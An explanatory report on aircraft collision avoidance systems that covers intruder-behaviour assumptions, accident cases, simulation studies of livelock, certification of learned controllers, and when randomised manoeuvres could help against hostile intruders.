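# Unpredictable intruder aircraft and the assurance of learned or non-deterministic avoidance controllers

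## How aircraft avoid each other, and who the intruder is

Airborne collision avoidance is the last safeguard against a mid-air collision. Equipment on board detects nearby traffic, judges whether a collision is near, and gives the pilot or autopilot a manoeuvre to prevent it. Before this equipment may fly, its makers must show that it is safe around other aircraft, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. This is even harder when the controller that picks the manoeuvre was produced by training or can act differently in the same situation.

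### Three layers of separation

Most aircraft never come close enough to need collision avoidance, because planning and air traffic control keep them apart. Planning covers the design of the airspace and of each flight. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of assigning odd altitudes to eastbound flights and even ones to westbound flights. Tactical control resolves the conflicts that remain. A controller on the ground tells one aircraft to turor hold its altitude, or, where there is no controller, pilots watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them. Collision avoidance takes over in roughly the last minute before an impact. If it fails, only chance can prevent the collision, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation.

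The layers work very well for airliners. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. The rate for American general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, is about one per 4 million. Its pilots rely far more on their eyes, and few of their aircraft carry collision avoidance equipment.

Because avoidance equipment is the last layer, it is needed only after planning and air traffic control have both failed. By then something unusual has already happened, such as a misheard instruction, a wrong altitude, or a pilot not seeing the other aircraft, so these encounters are not representative of everyday flying.

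The ownship is the aircraft whose controller is under discussion, and an intruder is any other aircraft it may have to avoid. The word "intruder" doesn't imply bad intent, since even an airliner on its correct route is an intruder to the airliner beside it. A cooperative intruder reports its position through a transponder, which is a radio that answers interrogations with identity and altitude, or by regularly broadcasting the position it gets from satellite navigation. A non-cooperative intruder, such as many gliders and ultralights, doesn't report its position in either way, so the ownship can find it only with radar or cameras.

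An intruder can also switch groups in mid-flight. In 2006, a Boeing 737 collided over Brazil with a business jet whose crew had not noticed that its transponder had stopped working. Both aircraft carried collision avoidance equipment, but the 737's could not detect the jet, and all 154 people on the airliner died. Even a cooperative intruder does not necessarily share its plans. Its transponder replies contain its identity and altitude, and the ownship calculates its distance from the time a reply takes to arrive, but this information does not show whether the intruder's pilot is about to turn.

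### Measuring safety

An advisory is a manoeuvre instruction from the collision avoidance system, such as "climb" or "turn left". Engineers judge advisories by how often they prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), an event in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same moment. This definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision. The dimensions suit crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones.

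The standard measure of benefit is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter, with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter, without the system})}$$

A risk ratio of 10% means that a tenth as many NMACs happen with the system as without it. The count with the system includes NMACs that the system causes by steering an aircraft into a conflict that would not otherwise have occurred.

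### TCAS II, a controller written by hand

Most airliners today use TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. EUROCONTROL counts at least 25,000 aircraft that carry it. People wrote its logic as a long set of if-then rules, and the core is simple enough to follow by hand.

TCAS II interrogates the transponders around it, as often as once a second, and uses the replies to find each intruder's distance, altitude and rough bearing. The bearing is too inaccurate to support a turn, so every advisory is vertical. The system assumes both aircraft will continue in straight lines at constant speed. It divides distance by closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach, and alerts the pilot when that time falls below a threshold. The FAA's booklet on version 7.1 gives thresholds for aircraft between 5,000 and 10,000 ft of 40 seconds for a traffic alert, which only shows the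 pilot where to look, and 25 seconds for an advisory. Above 20,000 ft the thresholds are 48 and 35 seconds. Two aircraft converging slowly could get very close before reaching the time threshold, so a fixed minimum distance also triggers the alert. In both cases, the system alerts the pilot only if the altitudes are also in conflict.

The logic then chooses between a climb and a descent by calculating where each would put the ownship at closest approach. Both calculations assume that the pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity up to 1,500 ft per minute. The logic selects the direction that gives more vertical separation, except that it avoids crossing the intruder's altitude if it can get the required separation without doing so. The required separation ranges from 300 ft at low altitude to 700 ft at the highest altitudes.

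Once the logic has chosen a direction, it selects the weakest advisory that still achieves the required separation. Katz and colleagues give an example in which the ownship should go down and needs 400 ft of separation. The possible advisories are to limit the climb to 500 ft per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 ft per minute, or descend at 2,500 ft per minute. Descending at 1,500 ft per minute is the weakest that achieves 400 ft, so the pilot hears "descend". Weak advisories keep the aircraft near its assigned path and disturb air traffic control less. The exception is that Version 7.1 issues a level-off advisory where the older logic would have issued one to partially reduce the climb or descent, because some pilots had misunderstood the old wording and increased their vertical speed.

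If the intruder also carries TCAS II, the two systems coordinate by radio. The aircraft with the lower transponder address selects its maneuver first and sends the other a restriction such as "do not climb". The other aircraft then selects a compatible maneuver.

The margins in this calculation are thin. An ownship in level flight at 8,000 ft might receive a "descend" advisory 25 seconds before closest approach. The pilot takes five seconds to react and the descent takes about three more to build up, so by closest approach the aircraft is some 460 ft lower than it would have been. The required vertical separation at that altitude is 350 ft. But the intruder, level at the same altitude when the advisory came, might start down with 17 seconds to go. Even at 1,300 ft per minute, which is slower than the ownship's descent, this would bring the two aircraft within 100 ft vertically unless the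 system revised its advisory.

TCAS II recalculates throughout the encounter and can strengthen an advisory to 2,500 ft per minute, allowing the pilot only 2.5 seconds to respond, or reverse it from climb to descend. But it always starts from a straight-line projection. The FAA acknowledges that the system depends on the intruder reporting its altitude accurately and not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory.

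### How much TCAS II reduces risk

The usual figures are that TCAS II cuts the risk about 8 times if one aircraft has it and about 62 times if both do and both crews obey. They go back to Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, who simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a probability model of American traffic. Without TCAS, about 3 encounters in 1,000 ended in an NMAC. They set their results beside earlier ones that used a model of European traffic. For version 7.0 the risk ratios were:

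| Intruder | American traffic model | European traffic model |
|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS II, crew obeys | 1.61% | 2.0% |
| Has TCAS II, crew ignores it | 9.85% | 23.1% |
| Has a transponder but no TCAS | 12.46% | 23.1% |

The factor of 62 therefore applies when the intruder behaves exactly as the ownship's system assumes. When one crew ignores its advisory, the factor falls to about 10, and the NMACs that TCAS itself causes rise from 0.31% to 4.49% of the baseline.

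A risk ratio depends on the assumed population of intruders as well as on the controller. The avoidance logic is the same in both columns, yet against an intruder without TCAS it reduces risk by a factor of 8 in the American encounters and a little over 4 in the European ones. Espindle and colleagues point to vertical manoeuvring, because sudden climbs and descents disrupt the system's estimate of where the intruder is going. In the American encounters 60 to 75% of aircraft were in level flight, against 35 to 55% in the European ones. Their breakdown of the American results supports this explanation, with a risk ratio of 10.81% against level intruders and 16.10% against the rest. It also suggests that manoeuvring explains only part of the gap, since an American model with no level intruders would still give only 16%, well short of the European 23%. They note that the two models differ in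 other ways too.

### ACAS X and uncrewed aircraft

TCAS II produces too many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, and its rules are so entangled that a small change to one can have effects that are hard to foresee. For these reasons the FAA began to support a successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), in the early 2010s. It is a family with a common method:

- ACAS Xa replaces TCAS II on large aircraft and gives the same vertical advisories. Its companion, Xo, handles special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways.
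- ACAS Xu is for larger uncrewed aircraft and can order turns as well as climbs and descents.
- ACAS sXu does the same for small drones.
- ACAS Xr is for helicopters and other rotorcraft.

All of these have published standards except Xr, which EUROCONTROL described as forthcoming in April 2025. A European Union regulation (2025) requires larger turbine aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, but exempts uncrewed aircraft.

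The case for Xr became prominent after a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. The trade outlet FlightGlobal reports that, in an FAA simulation, a prototype of Xr on the helicopter would have given its crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact. Neither TCAS II nor ACAS Xa would have issued a manoeuvre advisory, because both suppress these advisories close to the ground.

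An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to look out for other aircraft, so it relies entirely on electronic detect-and-avoid systems. *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) describes their two functions. Guidance to "remain well clear" helps the remote pilot stop a conflict from becoming dangerous, and collision avoidance issues last-resort advisories, which the aircraft may carry out by itself if the pilot does not respond. The radio link and the remote pilot both add delay. The paper's simulations used delays of one second for an automatic response, four for a quick pilot and twelve for a slow one.

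They mainly object that the current standards use only positions and speeds, not planned routes, although the pilot and air traffic control usually have the route. In simulated encounters between aircraft with ACAS Xu, they found cases of livelock, in which an aircraft turned away from the other, turned back towards its course, met the conflict again, and never reached its destination. Sharing planned routes with the avoidance system would therefore remove part of an intruder's unpredictability.

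### Three other kinds of controller

Every such controller follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. The policy of TCAS II is a set of hand-written rules. ACAS X stores its policy in an optimised table, which lists a penalty for each possible advisory in each combination of quantities such as relative altitude, vertical speeds and time to closest approach. Engineers compute these penalties beforehand from a model in which intruders move at random. In flight, the system looks up the current situation, weighting nearby entries to allow for sensor error, and issues the advisory with the lowest penalty.

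The ACAS Xu table takes up about 5 gigabytes, a lot for avionics, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it in a small fraction of the space. A neural network is a large formula with numerical weights, which are adjusted during training until its output is close to the table's values. The network does not reproduce the table perfectly, but it can be checked against the table.

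Reinforcement learning does not need a table. The controller starts with an arbitrary policy, flies simulated encounters, and adjusts its policy to earn more rewards and fewer penalties. This avoids dividing a continuous world into table cells, and it can handle situations with too many variables for any table. Katz and colleagues warn that the results are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe. There is also no independent statement of the right answer in each situation, only the rewards and simulated intruders that the designers chose.

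### How regulators approve airborne software

Approval of a collision avoidance system begins with an agreed standard. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers at RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe set the required performance and the tests. For these systems, they also publish the logic itself, as pseudocode for TCAS II and as program code for ACAS X. The FAA then issues an order specifying how manufacturers should build compliant units, and separately approves the installation on each aircraft type.

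The software in the unit must also satisfy the general rules for airborne systems. Engineers following ARP4754, a guideline from the engineering society SAE International, start with the whole aircraft and work down to its systems. They list each function and grade the effect of its failing or giving a wrong output as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. The grade sets an assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. Engineers also validate the requirements by giving reasons to think they are correct and complete.

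DO-178C, RTCA's standard for software, starts from those requirements. Developers refine them into detailed requirements and then into code, and record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. They also trace all code back to the requirements, so that none exists without a reason. Developers then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. The level measures how carefully people built and checked the software and doesn't give a probability of failure.

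This works well for rules that a person wrote, because a reviewer can point to the lines of code that determine whether the aircraft climbs or descends. A reviewer can't trace the individual weights of a neural network to requirements in the same way, so regulators are drafting separate rules for machine learning. Even for hand-written code, the method mainly shows that the software matches its requirements. Simulated encounters and experience are needed to judge whether those requirements suit real traffic.

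TCAS II has already failed on that second question. In 2000 European analysts found in simulations that version 7.0 could fail to reverse an advisory when two aircraft at nearly the same height were both climbing or both descending and only one was obeying its advisory. Two airliners came within metres of each other over Japan in January 2001, and in July 2002 a passenger jet and a freighter collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its advisory. Espindle and colleagues connect both events with the missing reversal. Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008, changed the published logic to fix the problem. With one crew ignoring its advisory, the change lowered the risk ratio only from 9.85% to 9.61% in the American traffic model, but from 23.1% to 20.2% in the European model, so its apparent benefit depended heavily on which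 intruders the engineers had assumed.

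## What it means for an intruder to be unpredictable

A controller's measured benefit can depend heavily on what is assumed about the intruders, so anyone who wants to prove that a controller is safe must first state those assumptions. Calling intruders "unpredictable" isn't enough, because the word covers several different assumptions, and some allow much stronger proofs than others.

### Position now, and movement next

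An avoidance system can't measure exactly where the intruder is or predict with certainty what it will do next. Better sensors improve the estimate of the intruder's present position and speed, but they can't detect a turn that its pilot hasn't begun.

Suppose an intruder is 25 seconds from closest approach, and the system's estimate of the intruder's vertical speed is wrong by 200 ft per minute. By closest approach, the predicted height is wrong by about 80 ft. Now suppose the estimate is perfect, but the intruder's pilot immediately starts to climb, accelerating at a quarter of gravity up to 1,500 ft per minute. After 25 seconds the intruder is nearly 600 ft above its predicted height, which is about seven times the error caused by the wrong speed estimate.

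TCAS II and ACAS X handle sensor error differently. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS II uses a single best estimate of the intruder's position and speed, and withholds its advisory if the intruder's track is very uncertain. ACAS X assigns a weight to each of a set of possible positions and speeds, and uses all of them to select an advisory.

### Five assumptions about the intruder's acceleration

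An intruder's future path depends on its present position and velocity and on how it accelerates from then on. Let $x_t$ stand for the positions and velocities of both aircraft at time $t$, and $u_t$ for the intruder's acceleration. A designer can make five different assumptions about $u_t$:

| Intruder | Assumption | What the designer can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Known distribution | $u_t$ is random, with known probabilities $p(u \mid x_t)$ | The probability of an NMAC, and which policy makes it lowest |
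| Unknown distribution | $u_t$ is random, but nobody knows $p$ | A limit on the probability of an NMAC, at a stated confidence, if future encounters resemble the recorded ones |
| Bounded | $u_t$ lies in a known set $U$ | That no NMAC can happen from certain starting positions, but not how likely one is from the others |
| Reactive | $u_t$ depends on what the ownship does | How the two aircraft behave together, if the designer knows the intruder's response |
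| Hostile | The intruder chooses $u_t$ from $U$ to cause a collision | The same guarantee as for a bounded intruder, but nothing outside it |

The simplest case of a known distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, in which gentle accelerations are common and violent ones are rare. If the distribution is unknown, the designer has to count NMACs over many encounters. If 3,000 independent encounters produce none, the designer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This bound holds for any distribution, provided the distribution doesn't change.

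A reactive intruder makes recorded traffic less useful. When engineers replay a recorded encounter with a new controller on the ownship, the ownship takes a new path but the recorded intruder flies as before, even though a real pilot might have responded to the change.

The assumptions overlap. A reactive intruder still has a maximum climb rate, so a guarantee that covers every acceleration in $U$ also covers its reactions, as well as those of a hostile intruder with the same performance. Where no guarantee is possible, a designer may accept the risk from ordinary traffic because the most dangerous manoeuvre is rare, but a hostile pilot would look for that manoeuvre.

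### Crews who followed the controller

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 airliner were flying at 36,000 ft on crossing courses near Überlingen. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events in both cockpits in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both crews received a traffic alert 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 ft. They were just starting down when their TCAS issued a "climb" advisory, and in the same second the Boeing's TCAS issued "descend". The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. The Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller didn't hear it. The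 two aircraft met at 34,890 ft, and all 71 people on board died.

The avoidance systems had the positions of both aircraft and issued compatible advisories 36 seconds before the collision, but the Boeing's system could not predict that the Tupolev would descend. The Boeing descended 1,110 ft in those 36 seconds, so it would have passed well below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had climbed or stayed level.

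Of the five assumptions, an unknown distribution best fits the Tupolev's behaviour. Any reasonable set $U$ would include its manoeuvre, since it descended at around 2,000 ft per minute and, until the last second, the vertical accelerations that the BFU lists stayed within about 0.25 g of the level-flight value. But the designers could not know how likely a crew was to follow a controller's instruction that contradicted a TCAS advisory. The published rules and manuals on TCAS did not make this clear either, as the BFU found them incomplete and partly contradictory.

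The controller was responding to the same conflict as the avoidance systems, in the same few seconds. He told one aircraft to descend, and TCAS issued a descend advisory to the other. Such contradictory instructions are most likely in encounters where TCAS has to act, so it would be a mistake to model the crew's choice as random noise.

A similar sequence had nearly caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, a Japan Airlines 747 was climbing through about 37,000 ft, where a DC-10 of the same airline was cruising. Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, records that a trainee controller noticed the conflict but mistakenly told the 747, instead of the DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain kept descending after his TCAS advised a climb, while the DC-10's crew followed an advisory to descend. The two aircraft,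 carrying 677 people between them, nearly collided at about 35,600 ft, and the 747's evasive manoeuvres injured 100 people.

The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) reported the captain's decision a year before the Überlingen collision. The commission's final report, dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen, recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, state explicitly that pilots must comply with advisories. If such a rule works, crews will disobey less often, and any distribution fitted to their earlier behaviour will be out of date.

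### Washington, where the system withheld its advisory

An airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. This collision also involved an intruder that was not where it should have been. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the helicopter's crew believed they could see the airliner, but they were flying above the published altitude for their route. A blocked radio transmission had kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the airliner.

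The airliner's TCAS II detected the helicopter and gave the airliner's crew a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision, according to Wagner (2026), *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It issued no manoeuvre advisory, because TCAS II withholds all such advisories below 900 ft above the ground when the aircraft is descending and below 1,100 ft when it is climbing. Its designers chose these heights as a compromise to limit nuisance alerts.

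The investigators then simulated the accident with newer equipment. ACAS Xa on the airliner gave its traffic alert eight seconds earlier than TCAS II. When they also let it issue advisories down to 300 ft, the risk of an NMAC fell by more than 90%. A development version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter cut the risk by more than half, with the airliner's equipment unchanged. These figures come from simulations of one accident, so they don't show how much either change would help in general traffic.

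In the FAA's simulation, the prototype ACAS Xr issued an alert 73 seconds before impact, so the conflict was detectable more than a minute ahead. The Washington collision is therefore poor evidence that intruders are impossible to predict. The airliner's TCAS did what its specification required. FlightGlobal reports that Wes Olson of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told the NTSB's hearing that ACAS X could also handle unexpected manoeuvres better than TCAS. That would not have helped the airliner, because ACAS Xa currently has the same height limits as TCAS.

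It is less clear what the helicopter's crew would have done with 73 seconds' warning. Airlines train pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone, and this crew thought they already had the airliner in sight. The alert might have made them look again, or they might have taken it as confirmation. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the limits of seeing and avoiding other aircraft, including through night vision goggles, among the accident's safety issues.

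### A glider and a hostile drone

The main difficulty with a glider that has no transponder is knowing where it is. Its pilot has no wish to come close, and its performance limits are known. But if a camera first detects the glider at 1.5 nautical miles and the aircraft are closing at 270 knots, only 20 seconds remain, less than the 25 seconds that TCAS II allows for an advisory at 8,000 ft. If the camera misses the glider altogether, even a perfect model of how gliders fly won't help. Katz and colleagues note that cameras and airborne radars are difficult to model, so the designer has to justify assumptions about detection as well as movement.

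A hostile drone can exploit the ownship's response. If a drone on a collision course can match an airliner's climb of 1,500 ft per minute and copies each vertical manoeuvre two seconds late, the airliner gains only 50 ft of vertical separation, half of what it needs to avoid an NMAC. It would need a four-second lead to gain 100 ft. Reversing the advisory doesn't help, because the drone reverses too. The airliner can escape only by exceeding one of the drone's limits, such as its speed, turn rate or ability to see.

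The estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision assumes that aircraft collide by chance, so it does not hold if one aircraft is steering to hit the other. The usual safety measure, a risk ratio based on ordinary encounters, is therefore a very poor measure of protection against attack.

### Two aircraft that cannot get past each other

Aircraft with no hostile intent can also become unpredictable by reacting to each other. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, simulated pairs of uncrewed aircraft that both carried ACAS Xu. They modelled each remote pilot as a set of rules that follow the "remain well clear" guidance, which marks the directions and vertical speeds to avoid, and return the aircraft towards its planned course as soon as the guidance allows. ACAS Xu coordinates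 its last-resort advisories between the two aircraft, but not this earlier guidance.

The researchers built 72 encounters at 8,000 ft by combining two pairs of speeds, four crossing angles and nine combinations of climbing, descending and level flight. In each encounter, the aircraft would collide if neither manoeuvred. The researchers also varied pilot behaviour across 15 settings. Pilots followed the guidance, the advisories or both, and manoeuvred vertically, horizontally or both. In some settings, they first spent ten seconds coordinating with air traffic control, which raised the usual delay from 4.5 to 14.5 seconds.

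Each setting had one deterministic run per encounter, with perfect sensors, and ten Monte Carlo runs, with random sensor errors. The pilots' rules contained no randomness in either type of run.

In one encounter, both aircraft flew at 120 knots on courses 45 degrees apart, one climbing and the other descending at 800 ft per minute. With the long delay and perfect sensors, they wavered for a while and then passed each other. With the short delay, they never passed and kept turning away and back, in the livelock that Stroeve and Kroon also found. The horizontal guidance changed every 3.6 seconds on average. When the simulation ended, five minutes after the original collision time, the aircraft were still about 1,500 ft apart vertically and 6,000 ft horizontally. Together they had flown an extra 53,400 ft, or about 16 km.

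Sensor errors often ended the livelock, with the aircraft getting past each other in seven of the ten Monte Carlo runs. This was probably because the errors gave the two pilots slightly different guidance, so they stopped mirroring each other. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, an earlier version of the study by Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, used slower aircraft, which got past each other in only three of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, but in both versions small errors decided whether the aircraft got past each other.

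The table gives results for pilots who followed only the guidance. "Loss of well clear" means the aircraft broke a wider safety margin than the one that defines an NMAC; one condition for this loss is that they are within 450 ft vertically. "Prolonged" means guidance or advisories continued more than two minutes after the original collision time.

| Manoeuvres | Delay | Loss of well clear, perfect sensors | Loss of well clear, sensor errors | Prolonged, perfect sensors | Prolonged, sensor errors |
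|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical and horizontal | 4.5 s | 2.8% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 6.5% |
| Vertical and horizontal | 14.5 s | 9.7% | 4.2% | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| Vertical only | 4.5 s | 12.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal only | 4.5 s | 16.7% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 11.7% |

Pilots who manoeuvred only vertically never had a prolonged conflict, but they lost well clear more often than pilots who used both dimensions. Surprisingly, sensor errors reduced the losses in all four rows.

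Sensor errors did not always reduce the number of NMACs. When pilots responded promptly to advisories but manoeuvred only horizontally, there were no NMACs with perfect sensors and at least one with errors, although the Monte Carlo version, which included the errors, had ten times as many runs and therefore more chances of an NMAC. When pilots followed only the guidance, after the long delay, NMACs occurred in all three settings with perfect sensors but in only one with errors. A single run with perfect sensors can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

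The percentages don't show how often livelock would happen in service, because every encounter began on an exact collision course and the modelled pilots followed the guidance mechanically, with no controller to intervene. The pilots also ignored right-of-way rules, which require only one aircraft to give way when two converge at the same height and so could prevent the mirroring. But those rules often don't apply when one aircraft is climbing and the other descending, as in the livelock example. Stroeve and colleagues think controllers or more thoughtful pilots might break a livelock, but warn that an automatic system that strictly followed the guidance could get stuck in one.

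Real pilots vary much more than modelled ones. Stroeve and colleagues cite trials of an early ACAS Xu in which people took 17 seconds on average to respond to guidance, including coordination with air traffic control. They took about 2.8 seconds to respond to an advisory, but individual times ranged from under one second to over ten. They obeyed 94% of initial horizontal advisories, but fewer than half from the fourth update onwards, apparently because there were so many updates. A controller that often changes its advice can therefore make its own pilot less predictable to the intruder's system.

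These assumptions about pilots strongly affect the measured safety of ACAS Xu. Its developers had reported a loss of well clear in about 10% of a large set of encounters, but did not describe how they modelled the pilot. Among the simulated pilots who followed the guidance, the rate ranged from about 1% to 28%, depending on how they responded and whether the sensors had errors.

### Whether intruders can be modelled

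The claim that intruders cannot be modelled has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that nothing limits their behaviour, so a designer cannot prove anything about them. The weak form is that their behaviour has limits, but nobody knows how likely each behaviour is.

None of these events supports the strong form. The Tupolev descended at an ordinary rate, the Japan Airlines 747 carried out a normal instruction, and the simulated aircraft followed their guidance. A hostile drone of unknown design comes closest. It still has limits, but the controller's designer may not know its maximum speed or climb rate.

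Limits on an intruder's motion can be correct but too loose to be useful. If an intruder might accelerate up or down at a quarter of gravity for 25 seconds, with no cap on its vertical speed, it could end up 2,500 ft from its predicted height. A controller that guarded against this would react to large numbers of aircraft that air traffic control had already separated safely. Designers therefore need tighter limits, which an intruder is more likely to exceed.

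The weak form has better support, but it is too broad for everyday traffic. Engineers have recorded how aircraft usually fly, and the ACAS Xu trials measured how pilots respond. They know much less about the rare encounters in which planning and air traffic control have already failed. Überlingen and the Japanese near-collision show that crews in these encounters may receive conflicting instructions, and that how likely they are to obey an advisory depends on rules and training that can change.

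Livelock fits neither form. With perfect sensors, nothing in those simulations was random, and anyone who knew both systems and both pilots' delays could have calculated the outcome exactly. In flight, the other pilot's delay is unknown. Stroeve and colleagues therefore recommend testing avoidance systems across a wide range of pilot behaviour, which gives a range of risks instead of a single figure based on one assumed pilot.

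## Non-deterministic controllers, and networks that must match a specification

As livelock shows, behaviour can be hard to predict without being random. People often confuse unpredictability with randomness when they discuss the ownship's controller. Engineers call a controller "non-deterministic" for at least five reasons, and not all of them imply that it can act differently in the same situation.

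### Five uses of the word

| What people call non-deterministic | Example | Same input, same advisory? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | The controller tosses a coin between climb and descend | No, by design |
| Randomised search | A planner tries random paths and flies the best one it finds | Only if it starts from the same random numbers |
| Timing or arithmetic | A processor runs out of time, or adds numbers in a different order | Almost always |
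| Learning in flight | The controller adjusts its own weights after each encounter | Only until the next adjustment |
| A fixed network that people cannot foresee | A trained network turns left and nobody can say why | Yes |

The Dutch aerospace research centre NLR keeps a list of expected changes in aviation and their hazards. One entry, *Introduction of Non-Deterministic Approaches (NDA) and artificial intelligence*, last updated in 2017, covers probabilistic route planning, self-learning software and artificial intelligence in general. It lists the "non-deterministic nature of AI outputs" as a challenge for certification. But a controller that makes random choices needs many trials of the same encounter, while a fixed network gives the same output each time an encounter is repeated, so it needs trials of many different encounters.

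Timing can change a method's result even when the method contains no randomness. *Development of an Autonomous Avoidance Algorithm for UAVs in General Airspace*, by van Tooren, Heni and colleagues, describes an avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that plans its route with A\*, a search that always finds the same path from the same starting data. But the search stops when its time runs out, so a busy processor might find no path in a cycle where an idle one would have found it.

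Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A parallel processor may add in a different order from one run to the next. The resulting difference changes an advisory only when two options score almost exactly the same, and engineers can prevent it by fixing the order.

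Learning in flight is much harder to accommodate. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) point out in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* that civil certification assumes engineers specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. A controller that changes its own weights in service is no longer the one they verified. Jacklin (2008) reported in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that no learning flight controller had reached commercial use after five decades of research, and blamed certification. The networks in the rest of this section are trained only on the ground.

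### A frozen network is deterministic

A network is frozen when engineers stop adjusting its weights before it flies. From then on, it is a fixed calculation. If $v_0$ is the list of inputs, such as the intruder's distance, bearing and speed, each hidden layer of the network calculates

$$v_i = \max(0,\; W_i v_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where the weights $W_i$ and $b_i$ are constants. The function $\max(0, x)$ is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A last layer, without the ReLU, produces one score for each advisory, and the controller issues the advisory with the highest score. No step involves chance, so the same inputs on the same hardware always give the same advisory, provided the order of the arithmetic is fixed.

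People who call such a network non-deterministic usually mean that they can't predict it. *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)* (Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of determinism. A system has "ideal determinism" if exactly the same inputs give the same outputs, and "functional determinism" if inputs that look the same to an observer give the same outputs. The paper's example is a drone that turns right for an obstacle at +0.01° and left for one at −0.01°. The drone follows a fixed rule, but a pilot who can judge angles only to within a degree sees it turn right one time and left another for no apparent reason.

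They demonstrated the effect with potential fields, a method in which a vehicle steers as if its goal attracted it and other vehicles repelled it. They simulated five vehicles four times, with slightly different starting positions each time. The runs looked alike at first, but the vehicles then went round each other in very different ways.

Hand-written rules have the same weakness. TCAS II compares the vertical separation that a climb and a descent would each give, so when the two are nearly equal, a few feet of altitude error can change the advisory from a climb to a descent. Functional determinism therefore depends on how often a controller operates close to a boundary between advisories, and a trained network may do so more or less often than a set of rules.

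### A game of up or down

Real randomness does have one possible use. Suppose the ownship and a hostile intruder each choose up or down at the same moment, and collide if they choose the same. If the ownship goes up with probability $p$ and the intruder with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{collision}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

An intruder that knows $p$ will always pick the direction the ownship favours, so the collision probability becomes the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. A fixed rule, with $p$ equal to 1 or 0, always ends in a collision. An ownship that goes up 70% of the time collides 70% of the time. Choosing by a fair coin flip lowers this to 50%, the lowest possible against an intruder that knows the policy.

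The coin toss works only because the intruder can't predict the result. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a fixed formula and a starting value called a seed. An intruder that knew both could predict the controller's choices, just as it could if the controller followed a known fixed rule. A deterministic controller whose rule the intruder doesn't know, and can't infer from earlier encounters, protects the ownship about as well as one that tosses a coin.

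The game leaves out what happens after the choice. A real intruder can see which way the ownship goes and follow it, like the drone that copies an airliner's manoeuvres after a two-second delay. A coin toss prevents the intruder from moving in advance, but doesn't slow its reaction.

Most intruders also want to avoid the collision, and with them a predictable manoeuvre is safer than a random one. Neidhoefer and colleagues consider two aircraft meeting head-on at the same height. If each picks left or right at random, half the time they turn towards the same side of the sky and remain on a collision course. American regulations prevent this by requiring both pilots to turn right. A published rule always works in this situation if both aircraft follow it, although it always fails in the hostile game.

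The two games can be combined. Suppose a share $h$ of intruders is hostile and the others follow the published rule. An ownship that also follows it with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, collides with probability

$$(1-h)(1-p) + hp$$

Always following the rule gives $h$, and tossing a coin gives one half, so random choice is worthwhile only if more than half of all intruders are hostile. The share in civil traffic is far lower. Neidhoefer and colleagues make an exception for a drone in a war zone. A designer could also have the controller toss the coin only for intruders that appear hostile, but it would have to recognise them within a few seconds, and a mistake would make the ownship unpredictable to an aircraft trying to cooperate.

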